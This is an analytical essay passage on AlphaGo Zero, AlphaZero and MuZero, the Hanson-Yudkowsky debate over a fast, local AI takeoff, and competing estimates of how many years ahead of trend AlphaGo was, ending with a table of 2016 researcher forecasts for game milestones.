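AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while the Lee version had used 48. Training it must have taken far more than four, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says the three days of self-play also ran on four TPUs. At 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, 4.9 million games take about 1.6 trillion simulations, or six million a second for three days. A closely related program running on four TPUs later examined 80,000 chess positions a second. At that speed, the self-play would have needed around 300 TPUs.

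### The same method in other games

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, showed that one method could learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method that allowed for draws and no longer relied on the symmetry of the Go board. It also dropped AlphaGo Zero's 55% test and updated a single network continuously. With 5,000 TPUs generating games, AlphaZero passed the chess program Stockfish after four hours and the shogi program Elmo in under two. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, Elmo by 90 to 8 with two draws, and the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. But each game had its own network. Plaat points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well, and that people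 still designed the inputs, which used 17 grids for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi.

Richard Sutton pointed out in 2016 that AlphaGo had the advantage of being given the rules. MuZero learned to plan without them. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to turn a board or screen into a *hidden state*, a set of numbers with no fixed meaning. For any action, MuZero predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward, and from each hidden state it predicts good moves and the eventual result. It searches ahead through these states instead of real positions. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record on a set of 57 Atari video games. The main version trained on 20 billion frames per Atari game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous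 play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to use less data trained on 39 days' worth per game, and its median score was about a third as high, though still seven times that of human testers.

### What the two sides meant by foom

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about *foom*, their word for a takeoff so fast and local that one project outgrows the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects those posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

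Yudkowsky expected foom to come from self-improvement. An AI good enough at AI research could design a better version of itself, which would be better still at AI research, and the cycle might take only weeks or hours. Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow much faster than today's, but he expected that economy to start with software copies of human brains and its growth to be spread over many firms.

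They also disagreed about *architecture*, the basic design of a thinking system. As Yudkowsky remembers the debate, Hanson thought it mattered less than accumulated knowledge of each field and specialized parts bought from many companies. Yudkowsky answered that humans seem to owe a great deal to an architectural improvement over chimpanzees. Hanson replied that this looked like a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate culture.

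### Yudkowsky's case from AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program supported his side in three ways. It had discarded human knowledge of Go and become stronger. One laboratory had moved far ahead of everyone else. And Go programs had gone from no wins against professionals to far beyond them in two years, without the kind of self-improvement he had expected such a jump to require.

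Players had built up openings and tactics over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero started with none of them. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be arguing that the need for such knowledge was a barrier to rapid gains across many fields. The program's success is clear evidence that human knowledge of Go was unnecessary, but weaker evidence that discarding it made the program better.

AlphaGo Master had much the same design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. DeepMind rated the Lee version at about 3,740 Elo points, Master at 4,860 and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. So a program that used human knowledge had already achieved more than three quarters of the gain from Lee to Zero. Longer training may also account for some of the last 325 points. Still, the ratings partly support Yudkowsky, because the larger gain, from Lee to Master, seems to have come mostly from better architecture and training.

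People also contributed knowledge and skill that the program's inputs don't show, since even a simple design can take a great deal of skill to find. The psychologist Gary Marcus warned that AlphaGo might contain its programmers' implicit knowledge of how to build a machine for problems like Go. Plaat finds that the settings were published without a clear explanation of why they work, and that groups trying to reproduce the results spent a lot of time on tuning.

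Yudkowsky argued that if useful AI needed parts from a whole market, a single laboratory should not be able to get as far ahead as DeepMind had. He thought others couldn't quickly build their own AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) likewise calls the design effort and computing power behind AlphaGo unprecedented.

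The lead did not last long after publication, because outsiders reproduced the method and began improving it. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes several open programs based on the same approach, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, to which volunteers donated computing time. By February 2019, sixteen months after AlphaGo Zero appeared, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) had compared both with a third program, KataGo, which by a rough measure learned ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero.

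They could do so partly because DeepMind had published its method. A company that kept its method secret might stay ahead longer. DeepMind was also not the only source of the ingredients. Residual networks came from work on image recognition, and in 2017 Thomas Anthony and two colleagues had independently published the idea of training a network on its own search. DeepMind relied on shared tools, as Hanson would expect, but it needed only a few of them.

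Two years passed between AlphaGo's private win over Fan Hui in October 2015 and the publication of AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky said that nobody had come close to beating a professional before then. That is true of even games, but programs had been beating 9-dan professionals with a four-stone head start since 2012. He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He interpreted this as reality being more extreme than his own position, but it also means that his theory did not predict the result he was citing as evidence for it.

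AlphaGo Zero's training is a feedback loop, in which a better network produces better training data for the next network. But the program only became better at Go, and its learning method, which people designed, stayed the same throughout. Improvement also slowed. The 40-day run took about three weeks to reach Master's level and almost three more to gain the last 325 points. This is a modest reason to expect diminishing returns from feedback loops. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could redesign its own learning method, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

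### Hanson's replies

Hanson had first responded in 2016, when Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaGo's progress confirmed his side of the debate. Hanson agreed that a small team working in secret can improve a single product enormously. Such innovation is *lumpy*, meaning that a few advances provide much of the gain. But a nation's economy contains very many products, he argued, and its total ability grows much more steadily. A Go program has the scope of a product, whereas an AI that could do nearly every kind of mental work would have the scope of a nation. In his view, a large jump in Go was therefore normal and implied little about an AI with that broader scope.

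Hanson proposed that anyone who believed AI software was unusually lumpy should test the idea by compiling a formal dataset of software projects and innovations. It would record how widely each innovation applied, its cost and value, the size of the team and how much the team shared. If some group of AI programs had much broader and lumpier gains than other software, researchers could use the data to estimate the chance that one small team would gain a large share of the world's AI power. Hanson did not put that chance at zero, but he thought foom had received too much attention for its importance.

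Yudkowsky's 2017 post added another striking case but no such dataset. Games can supply a very small one. One reader of Hanson's post pointed to Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers, in which a program had recently beaten the best human players. The program had gained about 400 Elo points in its last year, with around 80 from each of two changes and the rest from many smaller ones. AlphaGo Zero's merged network and residual design were worth about 600 points each. Elo points from different games and tests aren't strictly comparable, but the Go gains look much lumpier. Both programs play only one game, so the comparison can't address scope, which matters more to Hanson.

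Hanson replied to the 2017 post that computer science had already produced many simple, general tools, such as fast ways to sort a list and linear regression, which fits a line to data. These tools are superhuman at tasks in many fields, but together they come nowhere near general intelligence, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of them. In his experience, most software problems need a complicated combination of tools, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. Architecture matters much less for these problems than it does in a Go program. He had estimated from past progress, averaged over all fields, that human-level AI might take centuries.

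A reader objected that AlphaGo Zero must be at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky's position. Hanson compared this to terrorism, where a big attack suggests that attacks are becoming more frequent, but every day without an attack suggests the opposite. Over a long period, he replied, the two kinds of evidence may cancel out.

Suppose one person expects a major new tool every five years on average and another expects one every two and a half. A tool is twice as likely to arrive on any given day at the faster rate, so the arrival alone favors that rate by 2 to 1. But the chance of exactly one arrival in five years is about 37% at the slower rate and 27% at the faster one, so someone who sees one arrival in that whole period should lean slightly toward the slower rate.

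This is a good reply to anyone who counts only the days with impressive news, but it is less convincing against the rest of Yudkowsky's argument because it treats all tools as alike. Another reader noted that earlier Go programs had combined many specialized parts, and that AlphaGo Zero was stronger without most of them. If new tools keep replacing complicated combinations, broad ability may require fewer tools over time.

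### What readers said would change their minds

Readers of the 2017 exchange asked each other what evidence would settle it. One who leaned toward Hanson said two findings would move them fairly strongly toward Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the human brain is basically simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. This reader thought AlphaGo Zero might be part of such a record but meant little as a single case. Someone else replied that it was more like a third or fourth case, since similar networks had already transformed image recognition and Atari play.

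Hanson had also named the brain as the best available evidence, because it is the only system known to have such broad abilities. A reader argued that its design must be fairly compact. The human genome holds about 770 megabytes, and humans share 98.8% of it with chimpanzees, which leaves only about nine megabytes to account for the differences between the two species. Another reader questioned whether the genome is the whole design, since it works only inside a cell and a womb already equipped to read it. Even if the first reader is right, a short set of instructions can build a brain with many specialized parts. The size of the genome therefore limits how much evolution had to specify, but we can't infer from it whether general ability comes from one mechanism or a combination of them.

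Others wanted evidence about research itself. One reader would expect a faster takeoff if studies showed that the speed of human thought was a serious bottleneck in important research, with thinking taking up something like 90% of the time. The same reader would also be moved by evidence that people differ in ability at important tasks mainly because of their own trial and error, not the culture they draw on. Eliminating thinking time would make a project that spent 90% of its time on thought ten times as fast, but would make one that spent 10% only about 11% faster.

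One reader would see evidence against foom if researchers worked hard on networks that rewrote their own weights and designs but got no large improvement. The reader thought foom was likely to be much smaller than Yudkowsky feared, though not impossible.

### Predictions for systems broader than a Go program

Hanson's argument that broad systems progress steadily relies on averaging. Suppose a system's total ability is the average of its abilities at $n$ tasks, and the yearly improvement at each task varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between improvements at any two tasks, the standard deviation of the total improvement is

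$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}$$

With 10,000 tasks and a $\sigma$ of 50 percentage points, the total varies by only half a point a year if the improvements are independent ($\rho = 0$), which fits Hanson's comparison to a steadily growing nation. If $\rho$ is 0.25, because some advances help with many tasks at once, the total varies by 25 points, and adding more tasks barely reduces it. The correlation would be low if broad ability needs many separate tools, as Hanson assumes, and high if a few general methods are enough, as Yudkowsky assumes.

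AlphaZero and MuZero raise the estimate for games because one method produced large gains in many of them, but the trained systems remained narrow. One reader of the exchange distinguished the network, which plays one game, from the whole apparatus, which can learn many. Hanson's comparison with a product fits the network, while Yudkowsky's argument is about the apparatus.

Whether the method works outside games depends largely on how easily it can practice there. MuZero could plan without the rules, but it still learned from years' worth of play in a working copy of each Atari game. Its developers did not address games with hidden information, such as poker. Most economic work has no simulator that makes practice as easy as it is in Go, and a mistake may take months to show up.

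Yudkowsky anticipated this reply. He suggested that Hanson's side might now assume that some facts about the real world are hard to learn even for an AI that covers centuries of human study in three days. He asked them to write the assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because being wrong would be disastrous. The request was fair, but the assumption was more reasonable than he made it sound. Three days of self-play replaced centuries of human play because a computer can run Go games much faster than people can play them, but it can't make a crop grow or a clinical trial finish any sooner.

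Even a high correlation would not be enough for foom, because foom also has to be local. If every company gets the same general method at about the same time, progress can be sudden for the world without any project outgrowing the rest. Computer chess also suggests that a new method may not lead by much when many people have been refining the old one. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, cited in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Counting the rest as draws, it scored 57%, a lead of about 50 Elo points. According to Katja Grace's figures, chess programs had gained about that much in an ordinary year. Frequent draws compress ratings at this level, so the real advance was probably larger. Even so, after learning from scratch for hours, AlphaZero was only somewhat ahead of a program built on decades of programmers' work.

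By late 2021 the broadest AI systems were large language models, networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky said then that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view had been. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed to start generalizing, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. But he also revised his view of takeoff, reasoning that if large gains could come without self-improvement, AI might stay for some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any foom began. He was not sure this would help.

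Language models are better evidence about the dispute than AlphaGo Zero because a single trained network can do many kinds of task. This favors Yudkowsky on architecture and is close to the evidence that Hanson's sympathizer asked for in 2017. Language models favor Hanson on human knowledge, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Their reliance on computing power also makes a local foom somewhat harder, because competitors can buy chips too.

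## How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about what AlphaGo's progress implied without measuring it. Measuring how far a program is ahead of its trend requires choosing an earlier rate of progress, a rating for the new program, and what to hold constant, such as the hardware. Depending on those choices, AlphaGo was anywhere from roughly on schedule to eleven or more years ahead.

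### What faster hardware contributed

In March 2016, Brundage made an early attempt to estimate how far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was, using DeepMind's figures on how the program's rating changed with its hardware. The smallest reported version used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics processor (GPU), and had an Elo rating of about 2200. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and its rating was well above 3000. Extra hardware alone had taken the program from amateur to professional strength.

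AlphaGo was far ahead of other Go programs in DeepMind's main comparison, but it ran on 48 CPUs and eight GPUs, while Crazy Stone ran on slightly fewer CPUs and no GPUs. Brundage noted that with one GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the experimental Zen19X.

This may underrate AlphaGo. Its neural networks run on GPUs, and having only one probably slowed the search a great deal. Brundage thought the best comparison would be with Facebook's darkfmcts3 on equivalent hardware, but the two programs used very different mixtures of CPUs and GPUs. The biggest version of darkfmcts3 had 64 GPUs and only 8 CPUs. He also wanted to see Crazy Stone or Zen19X run on a cluster as large as DeepMind's.

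AlphaGo's gain per doubling of hardware was not unusual for a Go program. Between the smallest and largest versions, the number of GPUs doubled about eight times and the number of CPUs about five times. The 800-point gain therefore works out to 100 to 150 points per doubling, depending on whether one counts GPUs or CPUs. Grace had found around 100 points per doubling for earlier programs in the middle of their range. It was unusual, however, for anyone to pay for so many doublings at once.

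Brundage then extended the trend to the match with Lee. DeepMind had run its hardware tests at two seconds a move, and the match would allow closer to five minutes. He calculated that if extra computation kept helping at the same rate, the existing program might reach a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level, without any design improvements. Grace's data gave some reason to doubt this, since each doubling of computation had helped less than the one before. But DeepMind was also improving the design, and it later rated the version that beat Lee at about 3,740.

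### Why adjust for hardware, data and effort

A chart of the best Go program in each year mixes very different projects. Crazy Stone was built by a single programmer with a modest computer, while AlphaGo was built by more than a dozen of the world's best AI researchers with an enormous one. Brundage argued that these were separate records of what small and large efforts could achieve, and that a jump from one to the other may be weak evidence of how quickly AI methods are improving.

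Brundage wanted to adjust for effort as well as hardware. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including computer Go specialists such as David Silver and Aja Huang, while Facebook had one or two people on its program. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari program to Go and got the same result. Some progress is to be expected when a large expert team takes on a problem that individuals and pairs had been working on.

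His last adjustment was for data. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games, and in March 2016 nobody knew how much it depended on them. AlphaGo Zero later trained without human games, so this adjustment turned out to matter less than the other two.

Brundage thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend on reported performance. After the adjustments, he thought it wasn't obvious whether it was ahead at all, because hardly anyone was modeling such trends rigorously.

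Only the gain from hardware beyond normal hardware growth should be subtracted from AlphaGo's lead, because the old trend already includes a good deal of that growth. Grace estimates that better hardware accounted for perhaps half of the old gain of a stone a year. Over four years at 200 points a year, for example, about 400 points of the trend would have come from hardware.

Adjusting for spending also explains a jump without making it any smaller. Someone in 2014 who wanted to know when a program would beat Lee had to predict Google's spending too. If a dangerous ability arrived years early because a company spent a hundred times more than anyone before it, the people responsible for safety would still have lost those years of preparation. The adjusted figure is useful for judging whether a similar jump could happen elsewhere, because a hundredfold increase in spending is much easier in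 a field that costs almost nothing than in one that already costs billions.

Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had waited ten or twenty years, the same methods on faster computers might have taken Go programs from amateur to superhuman play in one jump. If DeepMind had tried ten or twenty years earlier, the methods would probably have failed for lack of computing power. On that view, the size of the jump partly reflects how long Go had gone without a serious attempt.

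### Christiano's calculation

The most explicit estimate comes from a written conversation in September 2021 between Christiano, Yudkowsky and the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra about how AI would develop. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump and tried to work out its size.

If a program gains $\Delta R$ rating points in $t$ years, and earlier programs gained $r$ points a year, then

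$$\text{years ahead} = \frac{\Delta R}{r} - t$$

Christiano took the old rate of progress in Go programs to be about 200 Elo points a year. He put DeepMind's best program about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five, so the program was about 11 years ahead of the trend. He called the program AlphaZero, but the ratings he cited are those of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind rated at 5,185. The 2012 programs would then have been at about 1,985.

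He corrected for stronger hardware at the time of play, which accounted for at least two of the years. He also corrected for the ratings, which were probably too high because programs that play mostly against related programs tend to get inflated ratings at the top of the scale.

If each new version of a program beats the previous one 85% of the time, its rating is about 300 points higher, and ten such improvements add up to 3,000 points. But part of each version's advantage may come from exploiting weaknesses in the previous version that unrelated opponents don't share. The gain against those opponents would then be less than 3,000 points.

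With these corrections, Christiano estimated 7 to 9 years. Subtracting two years for hardware gives 9, and correcting for a further 400 points of inflation would lower that to 7. He later added that his best guess, all things considered, was probably 10, which he conceded was a lot bigger than the 5 he had started with. He did not explain why this was above his corrected range.

The early figure came from similar data, measured in stones. When it played Fan Hui, AlphaGo was 4 to 5 stones stronger than the 2012 programs, and DeepMind's best system later gained about 8 more. Christiano subtracted the gain expected from the trend and about 3 stones for computing power. He got perhaps 6 years and was willing to grant 5. Changing the unit should not have mattered much, since he defined a stone as a fixed number of Elo points. Most of the difference comes from the inputs. At DeepMind's conversion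 of 230 points per stone, a stone a year is 230 points a year rather than 200, which alone accounts for two years of the difference. The second calculation also used a larger total gain and a smaller deduction for hardware.

The answer is very sensitive to the old rate, as the same sum shows with rates from different stretches of the record.

| Period used for the old rate | Elo points a year | Years ahead, with no corrections |
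|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2009, about half a stone a year | 115 | 23 |
| Christiano's figure | 200 | 11 |
| 1980 to 2013, one stone a year | 230 | 9 |
| 2009 to 2012, Zen19's four grades in three years | 307 | 5 |

The long average is the most defensible choice, because the slow figure compares ranks from two different systems and the fast one follows a single program on one server. Still, the estimates range from 5 to 23 years, a much wider spread than the two to four years that depend on the corrections for hardware and inflation.

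### An early win and a much larger lead

Christiano thought that the first win over the best human players came only slightly ahead of the trend, but that the later programs, once progress had stabilized, were far stronger than the trend implied.

His argument about the date starts from the version that beat Fan. That version was 4 to 5 stones stronger than the programs of four years before, with about one of those stones due to hardware, so it was about as strong as a gain of one stone a year would have made it. The best humans were another 1 to 2 stones stronger. The gap between the 2012 programs and the best humans was therefore 5 to 7 stones, which the old trend would have closed between 2017 and 2019. On these numbers, the win in March 2016 came one to three years early.

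Elo ratings give a larger figure. If Lee was at about 3500, as in Brundage's projection, he was some 1,500 points above the 2012 programs. At Christiano's 200 points a year, programs would have needed more than seven years to close that gap. They took four, so the win came three or four years early. Christiano admitted later in the conversation that he had understated how much of the total gain was needed to reach Lee.

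Handicap games suggest that the win was hardly early. The projection from Crazy Stone's 2013 win with a four-stone handicap had programs drawing level with professionals in the autumn of 2016. The estimates disagree because they rate professional grades differently. computer-go.info treats a professional 9 dan as an amateur 9 dan, which is four stones above the 5 dan that Zen had reached in 2012. On DeepMind's scale, the same gap is more than six stones.

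Professional grades are close together in handicap stones, and Yudkowsky had asked whether they are also close together in Elo. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed Elo difference. A program with an eight-stone lead in this sense could not necessarily give its opponent an eight-stone handicap. This definition doesn't settle which conversion between stones and Elo is right for the strongest players, and Christiano said he didn't totally believe DeepMind's.

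### Was the measure chosen in hindsight?

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had looked back at the record and "fiddled" until they found a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what the history of chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. Going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in Go in four years seemed to him a huge leap.

Christiano answered, correctly, that the Go graph he relied on was older than AlphaGo. Grace published her survey in 2013 and measured progress in stones because Go players do, so the trend was not a product of hindsight. But the conversion to Elo came later, with DeepMind's paper, and the different dates for the win over Lee show that the conversion can move the result by several years.

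Yudkowsky also doubted that the 2012 programs had been 5 dan, except perhaps under narrow conditions such as short time limits. John Tromp's easy win over a program in 2010 gives this some support, although he lost the rematch. If the programs were weaker than their server ranks, AlphaGo's jump was bigger than Christiano calculated. Each stone by which the ranks were too high would add a little over a year to the jump.

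He also complained more generally that people who like smooth graphs can always find one. Even for nuclear weapons, he said, there must be some graph that makes them look like business as usual, perhaps destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry. AI Impacts, the research group that Grace helped to found, had looked at something close to this. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. It found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence was weak. Both graphs are accurate as far as anyone knows, and which to use depends on what one fears, so a government worried about a single bomb on a plane needs the graph of energy per weight.

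Playing strength is the obvious measure for Go, and Christiano's final estimate of 10 years uses it. By the end of the conversation, neither side was still missing much because of the choice of measure.

### Smooth inputs and a jump in output

A week earlier, in the exchange that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published, Yudkowsky had made an argument that does not depend on the exact number of years. He said that very little in AlphaGo was new, if one counts everything it shared with earlier AI, including matrix multiplication, yet it "broke trends on Go performance". However many technical precursors one listed, he said, they would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go strength. He concluded that a system with 95% of a later system's technology need not have 95% of its effect, or even 10%.

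The Go record supports him fairly well. The networks of 2014 were clear precursors, but on their own they were weaker than the best search programs. In 2015 Facebook's program reached 5 dan, a rank Zen had reached in 2012. Only one public program was clearly between that level and AlphaGo's. This was Zen19X, which reached 7 dan in January 2016, three months after AlphaGo had beaten Fan.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes an even clearer example, transatlantic flight. Airplanes improved steadily in speed and range after 1903, but ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing because no airplane could fly that far. In 1919 an airplane finally could, and a single flight raised the record speed about fourfold. Steady progress in range had made the crossing possible, so years of progress in speed showed up in the record all at once.

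This kind of jump is sometimes predictable. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have foreseen a large increase once rockets had the range to serve as intercontinental missiles. A forecaster who watches only the final measure will miss such a jump. For Go, a forecaster would have had to watch how well networks predicted human moves, as well as the ranks of programs on a server.

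Yudkowsky's examples show that smooth changes in inputs can produce a sudden change in output, but not how often this happens. Christiano thought it was rare for technologies that many people were already paying for.

### Neglected games and large industries

Christiano explained AlphaGo by saying there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go", so a well-funded team could make a great deal of progress quickly. In his view, new ideas usually start small, in areas few people care about. As a technology becomes valuable, more people work on it, they find the easy improvements sooner, and progress becomes steadier. He thought deep learning had already reached that stage by 2021 and was scaling up in an increasingly predictable way.

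Christiano accepted the atomic bomb as an extreme case, but pointed out that the United States spent tens of billions of dollars on the Manhattan Project and accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending at the time. Yudkowsky replied that he expected advanced AI to be different from earlier technologies, which was why he worried about it more than about coal or viruses. Christiano didn't object to that as a statement of Yudkowsky's view, but complained that it yielded no predictions anyone could check soon.

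Chess is a good test of Christiano's explanation because people had worked hard on chess programs for decades. Christiano asked Yudkowsky what a graph of chess strength would look like. Yudkowsky guessed it would show a small jump for Deep Blue, then a plateau, then another jump for DeepMind's programs, but said he had no strong opinion.

The largest jump AI Impacts found in the chess record came in 2008 and equaled about four years of progress at the usual rate, or 200 points at 50 points a year. Grace found that the Swedish testers had moved to faster computers at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points in the changeover, so the hardware may account for more than half of the jump. The list leaves out Deep Blue, so it can't confirm or refute the first part of Yudkowsky's guess.

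DeepMind's own results are better evidence. Christiano estimated that its method put computer Go about ten years ahead of the trend. In chess, the same method gave AlphaZero a lead of about 50 Elo points over Stockfish, or roughly one year of ordinary progress. Christiano's explanation predicts a smaller jump in chess because the game had received much more attention. Yudkowsky reasonably replied that DeepMind was aiming for a simpler and more general chess program, not the strongest possible one. That aim and the frequent draws in chess could explain part of the difference between the two games, but probably not all of it.

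A weakness of explaining the jump by neglect is that almost any surprising advance seems to come from a neglected field if the field is defined narrowly enough. AlphaGo belonged both to Go programming, which was neglected in 2014, and to deep learning, which was not. To test the explanation, its supporters would have to say in advance which fields are too crowded for a jump.

Even if Christiano is right, his explanation is only partly reassuring. He told Yudkowsky that if AI systems improved at AI research the way AlphaZero improved at Go, takeoff would be extremely fast. He also thought takeoff could speed up if, as in Go, spending rose quickly, in this case from a few individuals working on self-improvement to $10 billion within a few years. He was confident in a slower takeoff because he believed companies would invest heavily in using AI to do AI research long before it worked well.

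Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less than they seemed to. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours, or in a couple of years if the process was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano expected roughly the same couple of years. The size of the jump in Go therefore could not settle their argument, which was mainly about whether a two-hour transition was possible and how much AI would already have changed the world by then.

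### How common such breaks are

AI Impacts has published a timeline for Go but no measurement of the jump. Grace dates beginner-level programs to before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017, more than 30 years later. The 2017 date requires an inference, because three wins over Ke Jie that May do not prove that AlphaGo was better than him. By October, a newer version was beating the May version in 89% of games. On the Elo scale, the newer version would be at least Ke's equal if the May version could have won at least 11% of its games against him.

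Go programs took a long time, thirty years, to cross the range of human skill, but they could still have jumped near the end. They spent most of that time getting from beginner to strong amateur. Brundage was writing about the top of the range when he said that humans seem to occupy a fairly small band of possible skill.

None of the 21 completed case studies in AI Impacts' wider study of sudden technological progress covers Go. The only AI topics are chess and the 2012 image recognition program AlexNet, and neither produced a break worth ten years of earlier progress. The researchers examined 38 trends in subjects from bridges to superconductors. They called a break *moderate* if it was worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, *large* if it was worth more, and *robust* if they judged that it clearly departed from the trend.

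| Type of break | Trends with at least one | Share of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 20 | 53% |
| Ten years or more, and robust | 16 | 42% |
| A hundred years or more, and robust | 12 | 32% |

These shares are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain breaks. They also cover long periods, and the average chance of a large robust break in a given trend was about 0.1% per year. In the discussion of *a prior for technological discontinuities*, someone involved in the study compared its results with a separate list of apparent breakthroughs. Leaving out one doubtful case, three of the seven that appeared on both were real breaks. A dramatic reputation is therefore some evidence of a break, but not very strong.

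Go would be a moderate case if AlphaGo was 11 years ahead of the trend, which is Christiano's uncorrected figure, but would not qualify at his corrected figure of 7 to 9 years. It may not qualify even without the corrections, because AI Impacts measures each new record against the previous one. The table below applies that rule to DeepMind's ratings, with the earlier rate of progress fixed at 200 points a year.

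| Step | Elo gain | Years of progress | Years taken | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 programs to the version that beat Lee, March 2016 | 1,755 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| That version to AlphaGo Master, May 2017 | 1,120 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Master to AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 325 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

No single step was as much as ten years ahead of the trend. If DeepMind had kept everything secret until October 2017, the same progress would have appeared as a single jump of more than ten years. The measured size of a jump depends on how often a company publishes as well as how fast it advances.

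Grace also noticed that of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had a change that coincided with a break. She offered this as a quick observation that needed checking, but it suggests that a jump often starts a period of faster progress. Go fits this pattern, as the 19 months after the match with Lee added progress that would have taken about seven more years at the old rate.

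AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has seen no argument that justifies expecting a large jump in AI progress above the "extremely low base rate" for technology in general, though it treats the question as open. A ten-year jump like AlphaGo's would not contradict this view, because AI Impacts sets the threshold for a large jump at 100 years.

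### The estimates compared

| Estimate | What it measures | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | AlphaGo's reported performance | None | Perhaps a few years ahead |
| Brundage | AlphaGo with one GPU against its rivals | Closer to equal hardware | Slightly stronger, or level with the newest Zen |
| Handicap games, at a stone a year | Date of the win over Lee | None | About half a year early |
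| Christiano's stones, at a stone a year | Date of the win over Lee | None | One to three years early |
| Elo, with Lee at 3500 | Date of the win over Lee | None | Three or four years early |
| Christiano, first attempt | Strength of AlphaGo Zero | About 3 stones for hardware | 5 or 6 years ahead |
| Christiano, in Elo | Strength of AlphaGo Zero | None | 11 years ahead |
| Christiano, in Elo | Strength of AlphaGo Zero | Hardware and self-play inflation | 7 to 9 years ahead |
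| Christiano, final guess | Strength of AlphaGo Zero | "All things considered" | About 10 years ahead |
| AI Impacts, for comparison | Best chess program on standard computers | None | Largest jump 4 years |

The estimates differ mostly because they measure two different events. AlphaGo needed to be only slightly better than Lee to win in March 2016, whereas AlphaGo Zero was some 1,700 points above him on DeepMind's scale. The three dates for the win differ because nobody knows exactly how many Elo points separate a strong amateur from a top professional. Christiano's figures for AlphaGo Zero differ mainly because he changed the old rate of progress and the deduction for hardware as he went along. People lost at most about four years of warning before programs passed the best humans. The larger figures are relevant to how far a program can get past human level before anyone has adjusted to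 it.

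## Later game milestones, forecast and actual

AlphaGo is well known partly because it came early, so by itself it can't show how often programs master games ahead of schedule. A fairer test takes a set of forecasts made in advance and checks all of them, including those for milestones that came late. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports forecasts from 352 machine-learning researchers surveyed in May and June 2016, about two months after the match with Lee. The survey covered 32 tasks, eight of which involved games.

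### Eight forecasts from 2016

Each game question went to a random group of 24 to 44 researchers. Some gave the years by which a task would have a 10, 50 and 90% chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible after a fixed number of years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The median forecast is the date at which the average curve reaches 50%.

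| Task | Median forecast | Nearest result | Stated conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | Mid-2019 | None by February 2023 | No |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 | Probably |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019 | No |
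| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | Early 2023 | A 2021 program needed about two hours | Not by February 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Spring 2025 | Agent57 did so on 57 games in 2020 | Probably, five years early |
| Explain a program's moves in any game to a layman | Summer 2026 | Chatbots, from late 2022 | Disputed |
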